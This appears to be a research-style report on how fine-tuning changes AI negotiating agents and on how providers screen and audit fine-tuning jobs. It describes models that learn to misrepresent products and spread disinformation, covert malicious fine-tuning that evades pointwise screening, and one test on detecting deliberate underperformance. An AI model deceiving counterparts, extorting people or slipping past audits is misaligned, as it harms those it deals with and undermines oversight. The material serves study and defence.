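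### Training to win customers and voters

Many companies will have records of what customers bought but no labels showing which negotiations were handled well. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when a model learns from customers' choices. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write pairs of sales pitches for real products. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o mini, chose the pitch they preferred, and El and Zou trained the model on the winners. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. They repeated the experiment with election campaign statements and social media posts.

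After fine-tuning, Llama's pitches beat the original model's about 56% of the time with simulated customers, and real people preferred them in 520 of 925 comparisons (also 56%). The share of pitches that misrepresented the product also rose, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. For example, one pitch said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention.

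In their summary, El and Zou pair a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. Training on the winning pitches alone increased sales by 6.3% and raised misrepresentation from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41%. Adding the comments increased sales by 5.9% and raised misrepresentation to 2.60%, which is the 14% rise. These increases in misrepresentation are small in absolute terms, but a company sending a million pitches would send about 3,200 more misleading ones under the second method.

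Qwen's sales results don't fit the idea of a bargain, because misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to as much as 1.43% while its pitches sold hardly any better. In the election task, both Qwen and Llama gained votes and produced more disinformation. On social media, Qwen's disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, but Llama's fell from 7.78% to 5.53% while its posts became more popular. Greater success with an audience therefore came with more deception in most of these tests, but not all.

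False claims about a product would work in much the same way in a negotiation as in a sales pitch, where the customer can't make a counter-offer. A buyer who thinks a watch case is silicone may be willing to pay more for it, and the seller's agent can then ask for more without appearing any tougher.

### Accidental drift

None of these researchers rewarded lying. Miceli-Barone and colleagues even included a standard safeguard, a penalty that grows as the model's outputs diverge from the original model's, but the model still became less honest. El and Zou cite work suggesting that such a penalty can reduce the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow set of training examples, but with some loss of performance. A deployer who wants better prices may not accept that loss.

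Drift can also hurt the deployer. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiments, trained buyers became slightly more credulous when neither side knew the other's limit. The increase was only 0.11 on a four-point scale, but it appeared in about ten separate training runs. A company that trains its purchasing agent to push for lower prices could also make the agent easier for a dishonest supplier to fool.

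The rejected offers in Lu and colleagues' ultimatum game are another example. The training data contained only prisoner's dilemmas, and nothing in it taught the model to turn down 15 points in favour of 10. The researchers suspect that the small, rather uniform dataset caused some of the odd behaviour they saw elsewhere. They had chosen many examples in which cooperating first was the best move, and the self-interested version then cooperated first every time, even when its stated beliefs made defecting the better choice.

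All of this drift came from training on games, threats or persuasion. None of these studies fine-tuned a model on an unrelated task, such as writing brisker emails, and then measured how it bargained. El and Zou cite earlier findings that models trained on narrow sets of unsafe examples became harmful or deceptive in other areas, which makes drift from unrelated training plausible. But the emails in this example are harmless, and training on them could have a negligible effect on bargaining. A deployer could check fairly cheaply by running the same few hundred simulated negotiations before and after fine-tuning and comparing prices, agreement rates and the number of false statements.

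### Removing a disposition that someone trained in

GPT-4o's generosity was probably a by-product of training it to be helpful, and Liu and colleagues' buyer was soft partly because it lacked skill. Nobody had deliberately trained the models to keep either tendency through later fine-tuning. A developer who wanted a model never to threaten anyone could train for that in many settings. Removing that behaviour might then take more than 400 examples, but we can't tell from these experiments whether it would.

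Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, came closer to testing this, though in the opposite direction. They took Gemma 2, a very small Google model, and rewarded it for the points it scored in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Halfway through training they switched to a moral reward. One version penalised the model for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated, and another rewarded it for the two players' combined score. They report that the model could unlearn its selfish strategy this way, and that some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games. The test was weak, however, because the model had only just learned the selfish strategy, in one game, from the same kind of training that then replaced it.

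Some preferences shift without any training. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) studied how open-weight models divide a sum of money with someone else. Most offered close to an equal split, but the models kept more for themselves when the researchers disguised the task, for instance as a currency exchange. Control vectors, which adjust a model's internal activity while it runs, had a similar effect. They leave the weights unchanged but require access to the model's internals. Giving the model a persona had less influence. If a developer's preference for fair splits depends on the model recognising that it is splitting something, a deployer may be able to weaken that preference just by describing the task differently.

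The age and size of the models are another reason for caution. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are well behind the models that companies would use as agents in late 2026, and the open-weight models in the training experiments had between 2 and 30 billion parameters. Larger models' dispositions might be harder to change because the models have learned them in more contexts, or larger models might learn new dispositions from even fewer examples. Most of the games were also short, and the agents had no memory of earlier negotiations. Real suppliers remember who lied to them, so training on a long series of deals with the same partners might produce a more honest agent than training on single deals did.

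A direct test would start with a capable recent model that its developer had thoroughly and deliberately trained to refuse to make threats. Researchers would then fine-tune the model to earn more profit in negotiations where threats increase profit, and record how many examples it took before the model made threats. They would also need to check whether the model still refused in settings outside the new training data, since a refusal that disappears in price negotiations might survive in a contract dispute.

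## What screening of hosted fine-tuning checks

Lu and colleagues used OpenAI's own service to fine-tune GPT-4o to be purely self-interested, and whatever checks the company ran at the time did not stop them. Providers screen hosted fine-tuning mainly for content such as hate speech, sexual material and instructions for crimes, and a model that simply keeps more of the gain for itself produces none of these.

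Suppose a property company wants an AI letting agent that bargains harder. It has 500 transcripts in which its best staff lawfully ask for the full rent, set short deadlines and rarely give way. To fine-tune a model on them, it could send them to OpenAI, or to Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models on its Foundry cloud platform.

### One job from start to finish

The company first needs permission to train a model. OpenAI now accepts jobs only from existing customers who still use the models they have fine-tuned. Microsoft requires a cloud subscription and a Foundry project. Ordinary users of a project may train a model, but only someone with the owner's role may deploy it, according to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*. The company assigns these roles to its own staff, so they guard against careless employees but do not protect a tenant.

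To create a fine-tuning job, a customer has to specify a base model, a training file and a training method, according to *Supervised fine-tuning*, an OpenAI guide for customers. The required details don't include the model's purpose or who will negotiate with it.

The provider then screens the training file. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* (2025) describes an automatic check of the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the check finds such content above a severity threshold, which customers can't change, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. In June 2026 Microsoft was still using the same four categories in its general content filter, which grades material as safe, low, medium or high.

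The best evidence of how OpenAI's file check works is a rejection notice that a customer posted in the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*. The notice gives two possible grounds: the file "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies", or it is an attempt to create outputs that violate them. The words "too many" suggest that OpenAI tolerates a few bad examples.

If the file passes, training begins. The company can pause a job at Microsoft and use the partly trained model, but Microsoft runs its safety evaluation on that version first.

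After training, the provider tests the new model. OpenAI assesses it in 13 categories, each with its own pass threshold, and blocks deployment if too many examples in any category fail. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and refuses deployment if harmful answers exceed an acceptable rate. Microsoft keeps only the result, deployable or not, so there is little record of how close an approved model came to failing. OpenAI mentions the Model Spec in this process only to suggest that customers whose models have failed look there for ideas about extra training data.

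The provider can still monitor the agent once it is dealing with tenants. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says the company classifies requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches high levels gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it loses access. OpenAI currently blocks individual users for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. The models it offers for supervised fine-tuning are older than GPT-5, so this system might not cover the letting agent, although OpenAI says it runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models.

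Microsoft applies default filters to deployed models for its four categories, for protected material and for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read. The prompt injection filter protects the property company from a tenant who plants an instruction in an email. OpenAI recommends that businesses give each end user an identifier, so that it can block one person rather than the whole business. Tenants who chat with the agent on the company's website would probably be the ones with identifiers. Both measures guard against misuse by the person writing to the model, but here that person is the tenant, who might need protection.

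### What the harm categories leave out

The table groups the categories that the two companies use when they evaluate a fine-tuned model.

| Subject | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | violence | violence |
| Hate and harassment | hate; hate/threatening; harassment/threatening | hate and fairness |
| Sexual content | sexual; sexual/minors | sexual |
| Self-harm | self-harm/intent; self-harm/instructions | self-harm |
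| Crime | illicit | none |
| Advice that breaks OpenAI's policies | advice | none |
| Support for ideologies that break its policies | propaganda | none |
| Sensitive data | sensitive; highly-sensitive | none |

None of these categories concerns bargaining. The 500 transcripts would presumably pass screening at either company, and so would the model trained on them. The self-interested GPT-4o might have passed more easily than the original, since it did better on standard safety tests. Microsoft names manipulation among the risks of fine-tuned models, but manipulation is not one of the four categories it checks.

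OpenAI's closest categories are narrowly defined. "Harassment/threatening" covers harassment that also includes violence or serious harm, and "illicit" covers advice or instructions on how to commit illicit acts. A model that explained how to blackmail a tenant would therefore count as "illicit", but one that blackmailed a tenant itself might fit neither category if it threatened exposure rather than injury.

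OpenAI's usage policies cover more than its evaluation does. The October 2025 edition prohibits threats, intimidation, fraud and deceit. The letting agent breaks no rule if it truthfully tells a tenant that the flat goes back on the market on Friday. If it invents a rival who has offered €50 more, the policies appear to prohibit the deceit, but none of the evaluation's harm categories mentions lying. If it threatens to tell a tenant's employer about unpaid rent unless the tenant drops a complaint about mould, that is intimidation under the policies, but the evaluation would count it only if losing a job is "serious harm". A threat to send someone round to hurt the tenant clearly falls under both.

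The rejection notice refers to the usage policies as a whole, so OpenAI's file check might stop a dataset full of invented rivals even though the later evaluation would not test for them. The company does not explain in its guide how the file check applies the policies.

Adding a category for dishonest bargaining would help less than it might seem, because checks on training files examine examples one at a time, which is called pointwise screening. Someone reading a transcript can't tell whether "Another couple is coming at four" is a lie, since that depends on whether the other couple exists. Toughness is even harder to detect this way because it is a matter of proportion across many examples. Turning down one low offer is unremarkable, and each of the 400 examples that made GPT-4o selfish was a worked solution to a simple game. Covert malicious fine-tuning exploits the same weakness by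 hiding harmful training in examples that each look harmless, but the property company has no need to disguise its data.

Evaluating the finished model is more promising, since both companies already measure how often a model fails. Microsoft could in principle simulate rent negotiations in which it knows whether a rival tenant exists, and count how often the model lies about it. It would then have to decide how many lies to allow. For hard but honest demands, it is unclear what the threshold would be or why Microsoft should set it.

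### False rejections

Screening also blocks seemingly acceptable jobs. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* could not fine-tune any GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o model on a dataset that had been accepted for GPT-3.5. The customer had run the data through OpenAI's public moderation model at a very strict setting, and it flagged nothing. The rejection notice did not identify which examples had caused the problem.

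The same dataset can also pass once and fail later. A customer in the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* was training GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into analysis plans. The model failed OpenAI's evaluation, so the customer retrained with an earlier dataset that had passed, keeping every setting the same, and that model failed too. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this and that new jobs should work.

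The safety evaluation sometimes fails. *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, a report from February 2026, includes a log in which OpenAI validated the files in seven seconds and finished training 47 minutes later. The safety evaluation then hit an internal error three times, and the fine-tuning job failed. Other customers in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error* reported errors in the checks for hate, illicit and sexual content, one of them while training on data unrelated to those categories.

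Microsoft's customers have run into similar trouble. *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* (Cohen, 2024) describes a file that Microsoft rejected for violence although OpenAI's moderation tool had not flagged it. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) describes training data that did include violent material, which Ayala's organisation needed to build a classifier. Microsoft had already approved the organisation to modify the content filters on deployed models, but the training check still rejected the file. Microsoft does at least name the category and give line numbers, and it doesn't charge for a job that fails its checks.

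The people making these complaints have a grievance, and nobody else has inspected their data. The complaints show that unexplained rejections happen, but not how often. Ayala's case matters most for bargaining, because a deployer who wants an agent to resist extortion has to show it examples of extortion. OpenAI accepted a file of such examples from Oesterheld and colleagues in 2024, but their scenarios were fairly mild. The check might reject a dataset with realistic threats of violence, yet it would accept the property company's transcripts, which make an agent harder on tenants.

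### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning in three steps, which it announced in May 2026. On 7 May it stopped taking jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it cut off those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will be unable to create new jobs.

OpenAI says it is ending self-serve fine-tuning because fewer uses now require it, not for safety reasons. Its email to customers, quoted in Sawers (2026), *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, says that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, and that prompt-based approaches "are now cheaper and faster". Rinat Abdullin, a consultant whom Sawers also quotes, thinks fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with the alternatives. A customer in the thread *OpenAI’s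 self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money.

If OpenAI's newer models follow instructions better, as the company says, closing the fine-tuning service may do little to protect the bargaining disposition OpenAI trained. The property company could write "ask for the full rent and rarely give way" in a prompt, and a newer model would presumably comply more fully than an older one. Such instructions made little difference in Project Deal, though its agents were Claude models from 2025. Closing the service does more to limit changes that are hard to put into words, such as a particular salesperson's manner, and changes that OpenAI has trained its models to refuse when a prompt asks for them.

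### When the base model retires

A deployer who has paid for a hosted fine-tune cannot keep it indefinitely. When the provider stops running the base model, the fine-tuned one normally stops too. An adapter, for example, is useless without the original weights, which the deployer never holds.

OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with every fine-tuned version of them, on 14 January 2027. That is eight days after it stops accepting fine-tuning jobs, so a model fine-tuned to act as a letting agent in the first week of January would be usable for little more than a week. Some customers may be able to keep a model for longer by arranging dedicated capacity.

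Other fine-tuned models are already unavailable. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, the model to which Oesterheld and colleagues gave a surrogate goal. The schedule applies whether a model was fine-tuned to reduce conflict or to increase profit.

OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models it will retire in January. The property company will still have its transcripts, but it won't be able to train Luna on them through the self-serve platform. Its agent will go back to the disposition OpenAI trained, except where a prompt can change it. One customer in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* asked whether this meant the money spent on training was wasted.

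Microsoft allows more time. It set 14 October 2026 as the retirement date for the ordinary GPT-4.1, but fine-tuned versions can run until 14 October 2027. After that, calls to them return an error. Microsoft does not grant extensions to individual customers, though it has moved the dates for everyone. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a February post on Microsoft's blog, gave 31 March 2027 as the end date for fine-tuned GPT-4o. By June, the date was 1 October 2027.

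### Where deployers can still buy fine-tuning

The transcripts would be just as useful at another company. Microsoft's existing customers can keep training GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 until at least April 2027. New customers lost that option when the base models retired in October 2026, but they have others. Microsoft made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 generally available in May 2026, though access is still restricted. It also hosts fine-tuning of four open-weight models: Ministral 3B, Qwen 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b. Its 2025 description of the safety checks mentions only GPT-4 and GPT-4o models, so it is unclear whether the four open-weight models go through the same process.

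Microsoft has also begun to offer customised versions of its own MAI models. Microsoft's *Don't rent a generic model. Tune your own* gives examples such as analysing 5G networks and classifying aircraft reports. The company plans to license the weights, at first only to customers of its consulting arm, Frontier Company. Depending on the licence, a customer with the weights could presumably train them further without sending Microsoft a file to screen.

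Sawers reported in May 2026 that Google still sold business customers managed fine-tuning of its Gemini models, and that Amazon sold them the same service for Claude. Deployers who want fine-tuning can therefore still use closed models, even though OpenAI has stopped offering it.

Some services specialise in open-weight models. Together AI's *Together Post-Training*, from November 2026, advertises supervised and reinforcement training of Qwen, GLM and Kimi, three families of Chinese models, into "custom models you own". The customer writes the training program and Together AI runs the hardware. If the customer can take the finished weights away, no provider can retire the model, and the letting agent could bargain the same way for as long as the property company wanted.

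Larger companies are already going further than this. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and business information, began with commercial models and simple adapters, according to *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026). The models got better at the target tasks but worse at others. The company now takes a strong open-weight model, continues its pretraining on Thomson Reuters data and then puts it through several stages of post-training. Lorica names Cursor, Cisco and Reddit among the companies exploring similar approaches. A deployer that trains a model this extensively does much of what the original developer did, including the stages that set how the model bargains.

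## Covert malicious fine-tuning and audits of the whole job

The property company sends its 500 transcripts openly, and anyone at the provider who read a few dozen would see their purpose. Other customers use covert malicious fine-tuning, in which each training example looks harmless. They usually want a model that helps with requests the original refuses, and they want the provider to release it without noticing.

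A dataset can contain a pattern that no single example reveals. Suppose the letting agent in the transcripts lowers the rent whenever a tenant mentions a lawyer and holds firm with everyone else. Each transcript shows an ordinary, lawful negotiation, and only someone who compared many of them would notice who gets the discounts. Fine-tuning still picks up the pattern because it reduces the loss summed over every example, so a tendency too faint to notice in one reply can push the weights in the same direction hundreds of times.

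Stricter pointwise screening doesn't fix this. To stop a file in which the agent refuses too many discounts, a checker would have to reject every refusal, and then hardly any landlord could train a model. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* that pointwise screening is limited in principle.

The alternative is a whole-job audit, which examines the dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned model together.

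### An AI agent as auditor

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an AI agent that audits a fine-tuning job before the customer can use the new model. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, working from written instructions without any special training. It could:

- read individual training examples;
- get a summary of the whole dataset, which a smaller model compiled in blocks of 100 examples;
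- put the same question to the original and the fine-tuned model and compare the answers;
- run a standard test of 330 harmful requests and see how often a model complied;
- run that test in a form adapted to what it had found in the training data;
- write and run short programs.

The adapted test matters because a covertly trained model can behave normally under ordinary questioning. The auditor chose its own tools and continued until it had enough evidence, typically after about 20 steps. It then scored the job's risk from 0 to 10 and gave its reasons. Scores of 9 and 10 meant severe and systematic safety failures. The provider picks a threshold and treats any job that reaches it as malicious.

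Egler and colleagues ran eight harmful jobs and five benign ones through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and tested the auditor on them. The harmful jobs came from six families of attack in the research literature, including attacks that make a model misbehave only under a hidden condition and attacks that make bad behaviour spread from one narrow subject to others. The benign jobs included general instruction-following, proteins and disease, the Kashmiri language, and insecure code written for teaching. The auditor examined each job 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of harmful jobs and 100 of benign ones.

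As a baseline, the researchers ran the harmful datasets through OpenAI's moderation tool. It flagged nothing in most of them. In a dataset where 1% of the examples were adversarial, it flagged some of the ordinary examples but none of the adversarial ones.

The researchers also tested the auditor with fewer tools. The table shows the share of harmful-job audits that ended in a flag, at three false-positive rates. The false-positive rate is the share of benign-job audits that ended in a flag.

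| Tools | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Reading examples | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Reading examples and questioning both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same two, plus the adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Full set | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Questioning the models was almost useless by itself, since an auditor that hasn't seen the data has no basis for choosing questions. With the full set of tools and a threshold of 9, the auditor flagged each of the eight harmful jobs at least some of the time. In their conclusion, Egler and colleagues round the detection rate down to 50% and admit that attackers could still often get past the auditor.

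The false-positive rate is less reliable than the detection rate. It rests on one false alarm in 100 audits, and raising the threshold enough to exclude that audit would have cut detection from 56.2% to 6.2%. Even if the audits had covered 100 different jobs, one false alarm would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. The uncertainty is greater because they covered only five jobs, and real customers send in far more varied data.

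Pooling audits improved detection. A senior auditor that reviewed ten audits of the same job and then investigated further detected 49.4% of malicious jobs with no false positives, using only the dataset and questions to the two models. A single audit with those tools cost about $1, while the fine-tuning cost $120 on average, so even ten audits would be affordable.

### Base rates and human review

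Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are malicious, and uses an auditor with a 50% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. The auditor catches about 5 of the 10. It also flags 1% of the other 9,990 jobs, which is about 100 false alarms. The share of flags that are right is

d·m / (d·m + f·(N − m))

where d is the detection rate, f the false-positive rate, m the number of malicious jobs and N the number of all jobs. Here that is 5 out of 105, or one flag in 21.

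A flag is still informative, because it raises the chance that a job is malicious from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 21. A pass is much less informative, because about 5 malicious jobs remain among the 9,895 that passed, which only halves the original chance to about 1 in 2,000.

If the provider rejected every flagged job automatically, it would turn away 20 honest customers for each malicious one, so people need to review the flags. If each review takes two hours, which is a guess, 105 flags would take 210 hours, or 42 hours for each malicious job found. Reviewing all 10,000 jobs by hand would take 20,000 hours. The auditor helps decide which jobs people should review, but the 5 malicious jobs it doesn't flag would go unreviewed.

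When the auditor reports that the fine-tuned model answers a harmful request and the original doesn't, a reviewer can quickly check by repeating the request. Other flags need expertise or a policy decision. Egler and colleagues' auditor gave the protein job high scores because it mistook the data for false medical information, an error a biologist could have corrected. The Kashmiri model did answer some harmful requests, though not very helpfully. Its training data was benign, so a reviewer would have to decide whether the provider should release a model that an honest customer had accidentally made less safe.

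Reviewers may also get worse at the job over time, because someone who has cleared 20 flags in a row will find it easy to clear the next one.

This depends on how common malicious jobs are, and 10 in 10,000 is only an assumption. If there were more of them, a much larger share of the same auditor's flags would be correct.

| Malicious jobs in 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
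|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| 100 | 50 | 99 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 90 | 85% |

### Later defences

Egler and colleagues' auditor could not look inside the models, and the researchers expected such access to improve detection. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compared the two models' hidden states, the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer, and filtered out differences that reflected only writing style. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the method perfectly separated clean jobs from jobs in which 1% of the examples were harmful medical advice. Harmful answers didn't appear in the model's text until the share of harmful examples reached 7.5%.

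The method did less well when the training used a low-rank adapter, scoring between 0.82 and 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is a coin toss. None of the models had more than about 2 billion parameters, and Parekh lists tests on large models as the most important open problem. The false-positive rate was below 2.5%. At 2.5%, a detector that caught all 10 malicious jobs among 10,000 would also raise about 250 false alarms, so only one flag in 26 would be right.

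Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a model to describe what fine-tuning had taught it. They made hundreds of versions of one model, each with a known behaviour, and then trained a single adapter that makes any of these versions report its behaviour when asked. They attached the adapter to nine covertly fine-tuned models unlike any in its training. A summarising program drew up five guesses about each model, and in 57.8% of attempts one of the guesses was right. At least one attempt succeeded for seven of the nine models.

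That figure isn't comparable with Egler and colleagues' 56.2%, because it wasn't measured at a fixed false-positive rate. Shenoy and colleagues say their adapter has a high false-positive rate and often reports behaviours from its own training that the model being tested doesn't have. The approach might still suit bargaining, since one of the behaviours they used for training was always choosing the cheapest home. A provider could make versions of a model that invent rivals, threaten to walk away or never concede, and train an adapter to report these behaviours.

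Model diffing, which compares a fine-tuned model with its original, can miss real differences or show false ones. An auditor that compares only outputs can't find a difference that never appears in them, as *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) points out. Both methods tested in that paper missed a model's hidden assumption that its user was a woman. An auditor that looks inside the models may see differences that aren't real. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that fine-tuning can change how a model represents an old concept, making it look like a new one, and recommends treating each apparent difference as a hypothesis to check.

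*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that briefly retraining 3–25% of a model's parameters distinguished models with a hidden behaviour from models without one, which two standard probes had failed to do. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) compares several ways of finding hidden triggers when the original model is available, as it always is to a provider of hosted fine-tuning.

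Good results in such tests may not carry over to real jobs. *Diff Mining* (2026) cites an argument that models with one narrow implanted behaviour are unrealistically easy to detect. It also describes a contest in which auditors judged whether each of five models was deliberately underperforming and classified only one of them correctly.

### Designing an audit of bargaining

Egler and colleagues told their auditor to check whether a model refuses harmful requests and whether it responds harmfully to innocent ones. The auditor would probably give the property company's letting agent a low risk score. To find out whether fine-tuning had changed how a model bargains, a provider would have to test the original and fine-tuned versions in negotiations.

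*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of a fixed set of negotiations. Each of 13 agents took part in the same 1,800 price negotiations against simulated counterparts that followed fixed rules. Some counterparts were candid, some gave little away and some applied pressure. In some negotiations no price suited both sides, so the right outcome was for the agent to walk away. Because the counterparts' rules never changed, differences in the results came from the agents. An audit would also need to keep the negotiations fixed, with identical prompts and settings for both versions. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) warns that results in this field can depend on the choice of model and the configuration.

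A single score would not be enough. Zhang and colleagues break down the agent's average share of the available gain as

share of the gain = agreement rate × share in the deals it closes

Suppose the original letting agent closes 90% of possible deals and gets half the gain in each, so the company earns 45% of the possible gain on average. After fine-tuning, the agent closes 75% of possible deals and gets 60% of the gain in each, which earns the company the same 45%. But a quarter of the tenants who could have had a deal now go without one, up from a tenth.

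Prices are easy to score if the agent submits binding offers separately from its messages. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) uses this format so nobody has to interpret the conversation to work out who gained what. Lies appear in the messages, so counting them still requires scenarios where the provider knows the facts. For threats, the 101 scenarios that Oesterheld and colleagues wrote are a good start, but in all of them somebody else threatens the agent. The audit would also need scenarios where the agent could profit by making a threat. The provider should keep all the audit scenarios private, since a customer who had seen them could train a model to pass.

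Fine-tuning almost always changes something, so the audit also needs a threshold. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, choose between two hypotheses:

H₀: D(P, P′) ≤ ε  and  H₁: D(P, P′) > ε

Here P and P′ are the distributions of some behaviour score in the original and the changed model, D is a distance between them, and ε is the change the auditor will tolerate. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets, on each new batch of answers, that the models differ by more than ε. The test raises an alarm if the stake reaches 1/α, which is 20 when α is 5%. If the real difference is within ε, the chance that the stake ever reaches this level is at most α, so the auditor can check after every batch and stop as soon as the answer is clear.

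In one experiment, Richter and colleagues set ε to how much a better prompt changed a model's translations. The same idea would work well for price bargaining. The provider could measure how much an instruction to negotiate hard changes the original model's bargaining, and tolerate that much change from fine-tuning, since the customer could have got it with a prompt.

The test would also help with accidental drift. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned a model on groups of unrelated tasks and found that its answers became more toxic. One of the fine-tuned versions was more toxic than a version trained specifically to refuse less. This makes it more plausible that training on brisk emails could affect bargaining, though fine-tuning may not affect toxicity and bargaining in the same way.

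Small changes take many negotiations to detect. Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, use a standard result that the expected number of samples is at least

log(1/α) / KL(Q, P)

where KL(Q, P) measures how far the changed model's distribution Q is from the original's distribution P. Suppose the original letting agent accepts a certain offer half the time, and α is 1%. If fine-tuning lowers that to 40%, the audit needs at least 230 negotiations on average. If it lowers it to 45%, the audit needs about 920, and for 48% about 5,800. These figures assume that the auditor already knows the original's rate exactly and knows what change to look for, so a real audit would need more.

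Ordinary negotiations, however many are run, will not reliably reveal a change that appears only under a rare condition. Richter and colleagues say their test isn't designed for such cases. An auditor that reads the training data has a better chance of finding the change, because the data may show which condition to try.

Finally, the provider needs a rule about which changes to allow. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, offer a dataset based on human preferences for training models to bargain better. A customer who used it would fail any audit that treated every large change as a violation. Allowing deployers to decide how a gain is divided, but not to lie or extort, would lead to something like this:

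| Change after fine-tuning | Response |
|---|---|
| Higher demands, fewer concessions, more walking away | Allow |
| More concessions | Allow, but tell the customer |
| More false statements of fact | Reject |
| Threats of unlawful harm, or to expose someone | Reject |
| A large change in bargaining from a job with another stated purpose | Ask the customer |

Anthropic's constitution supports a rule of this kind. It says that when Claude's priorities conflict, being ethical, which includes being honest, generally comes before being helpful to the businesses that use it. The limit on false statements has to be relative to the original model, because current models already mislead the other side when that gives them an advantage, and a provider's own model would fail a test that required complete honesty.

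### Open and concealed aggression

The provider can read the property company's transcripts and predict fairly well what they will do to the model. It only has to decide whether to allow that, and a better auditor wouldn't make the decision easier. When a customer disguises a malicious dataset, the provider has usually already decided what to allow. It forbids models that extort people, and it needs to find out whether this job will produce one.

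The two questions are connected, because customers have a reason to hide only what the provider forbids. If the provider banned hard bargaining, some companies would describe their sales transcripts as customer-service training. Asking every customer to state the purpose of a job would help. The provider could then compare the model's negotiations before and after fine-tuning, and if the change didn't match the stated purpose, it could act on the false statement.

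A ban would also raise the base rate of violations, because many more businesses would like a tougher negotiator than want help with weapons. If 1,000 jobs in 10,000 broke the ban, and an auditor detected them as well as Egler and colleagues' auditor detected their attacks, 85% of the jobs it flagged would be real violations. It would also miss 500 of the 1,000, and the businesses that submitted those jobs would be negotiating against people who believed the ban was working.

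## Whether weights can be made to resist retraining

The property company could avoid providers by downloading a model and training it on its own computers. Nobody would screen the 500 transcripts or audit the result. The developer could not intervene after publishing the weights, so if it wanted the model to keep refusing to threaten tenants, it had to make that refusal tamper-resistant before release. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a trained property survives deliberate modification of the weights.

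### Tamper resistance as a curve

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make the work onerous. Tamper resistance can therefore be plotted as a curve showing how much of a property remains as retraining increases. The property might be measured as the share of negotiations in which the letting agent passes up a profitable threat. Retraining is usually counted in steps, where one step is one update of the weights from a small batch of examples. A second curve has to track general ability, because retraining can also damage skills a landlord needs the agent to have, such as adding up the rent.

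Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, combine the two curves in one measure. They retrain a model for T steps, test it at regular intervals, and compute

TRS(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t)

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ TRS(t) dt

The tamper resistance score, TRS(t), describes the model after t steps of retraining. The tamper resistance integral, TRI, adds up the scores over a run of T steps. The published TRI values are all below 1, so they are evidently averages, with the sum divided by T. In these experiments T was 500, with a test every 100 steps. Safety was the error rate on WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test of expert biology that serves as a proxy for knowledge useful to weapon makers. Capability was the average accuracy on three general tests.

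Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply the two numbers so that a model can't make up for the loss of one with the other. A developer could make any model perfectly safe by overwriting its weights with random values, but its capability, and therefore its score, would collapse.

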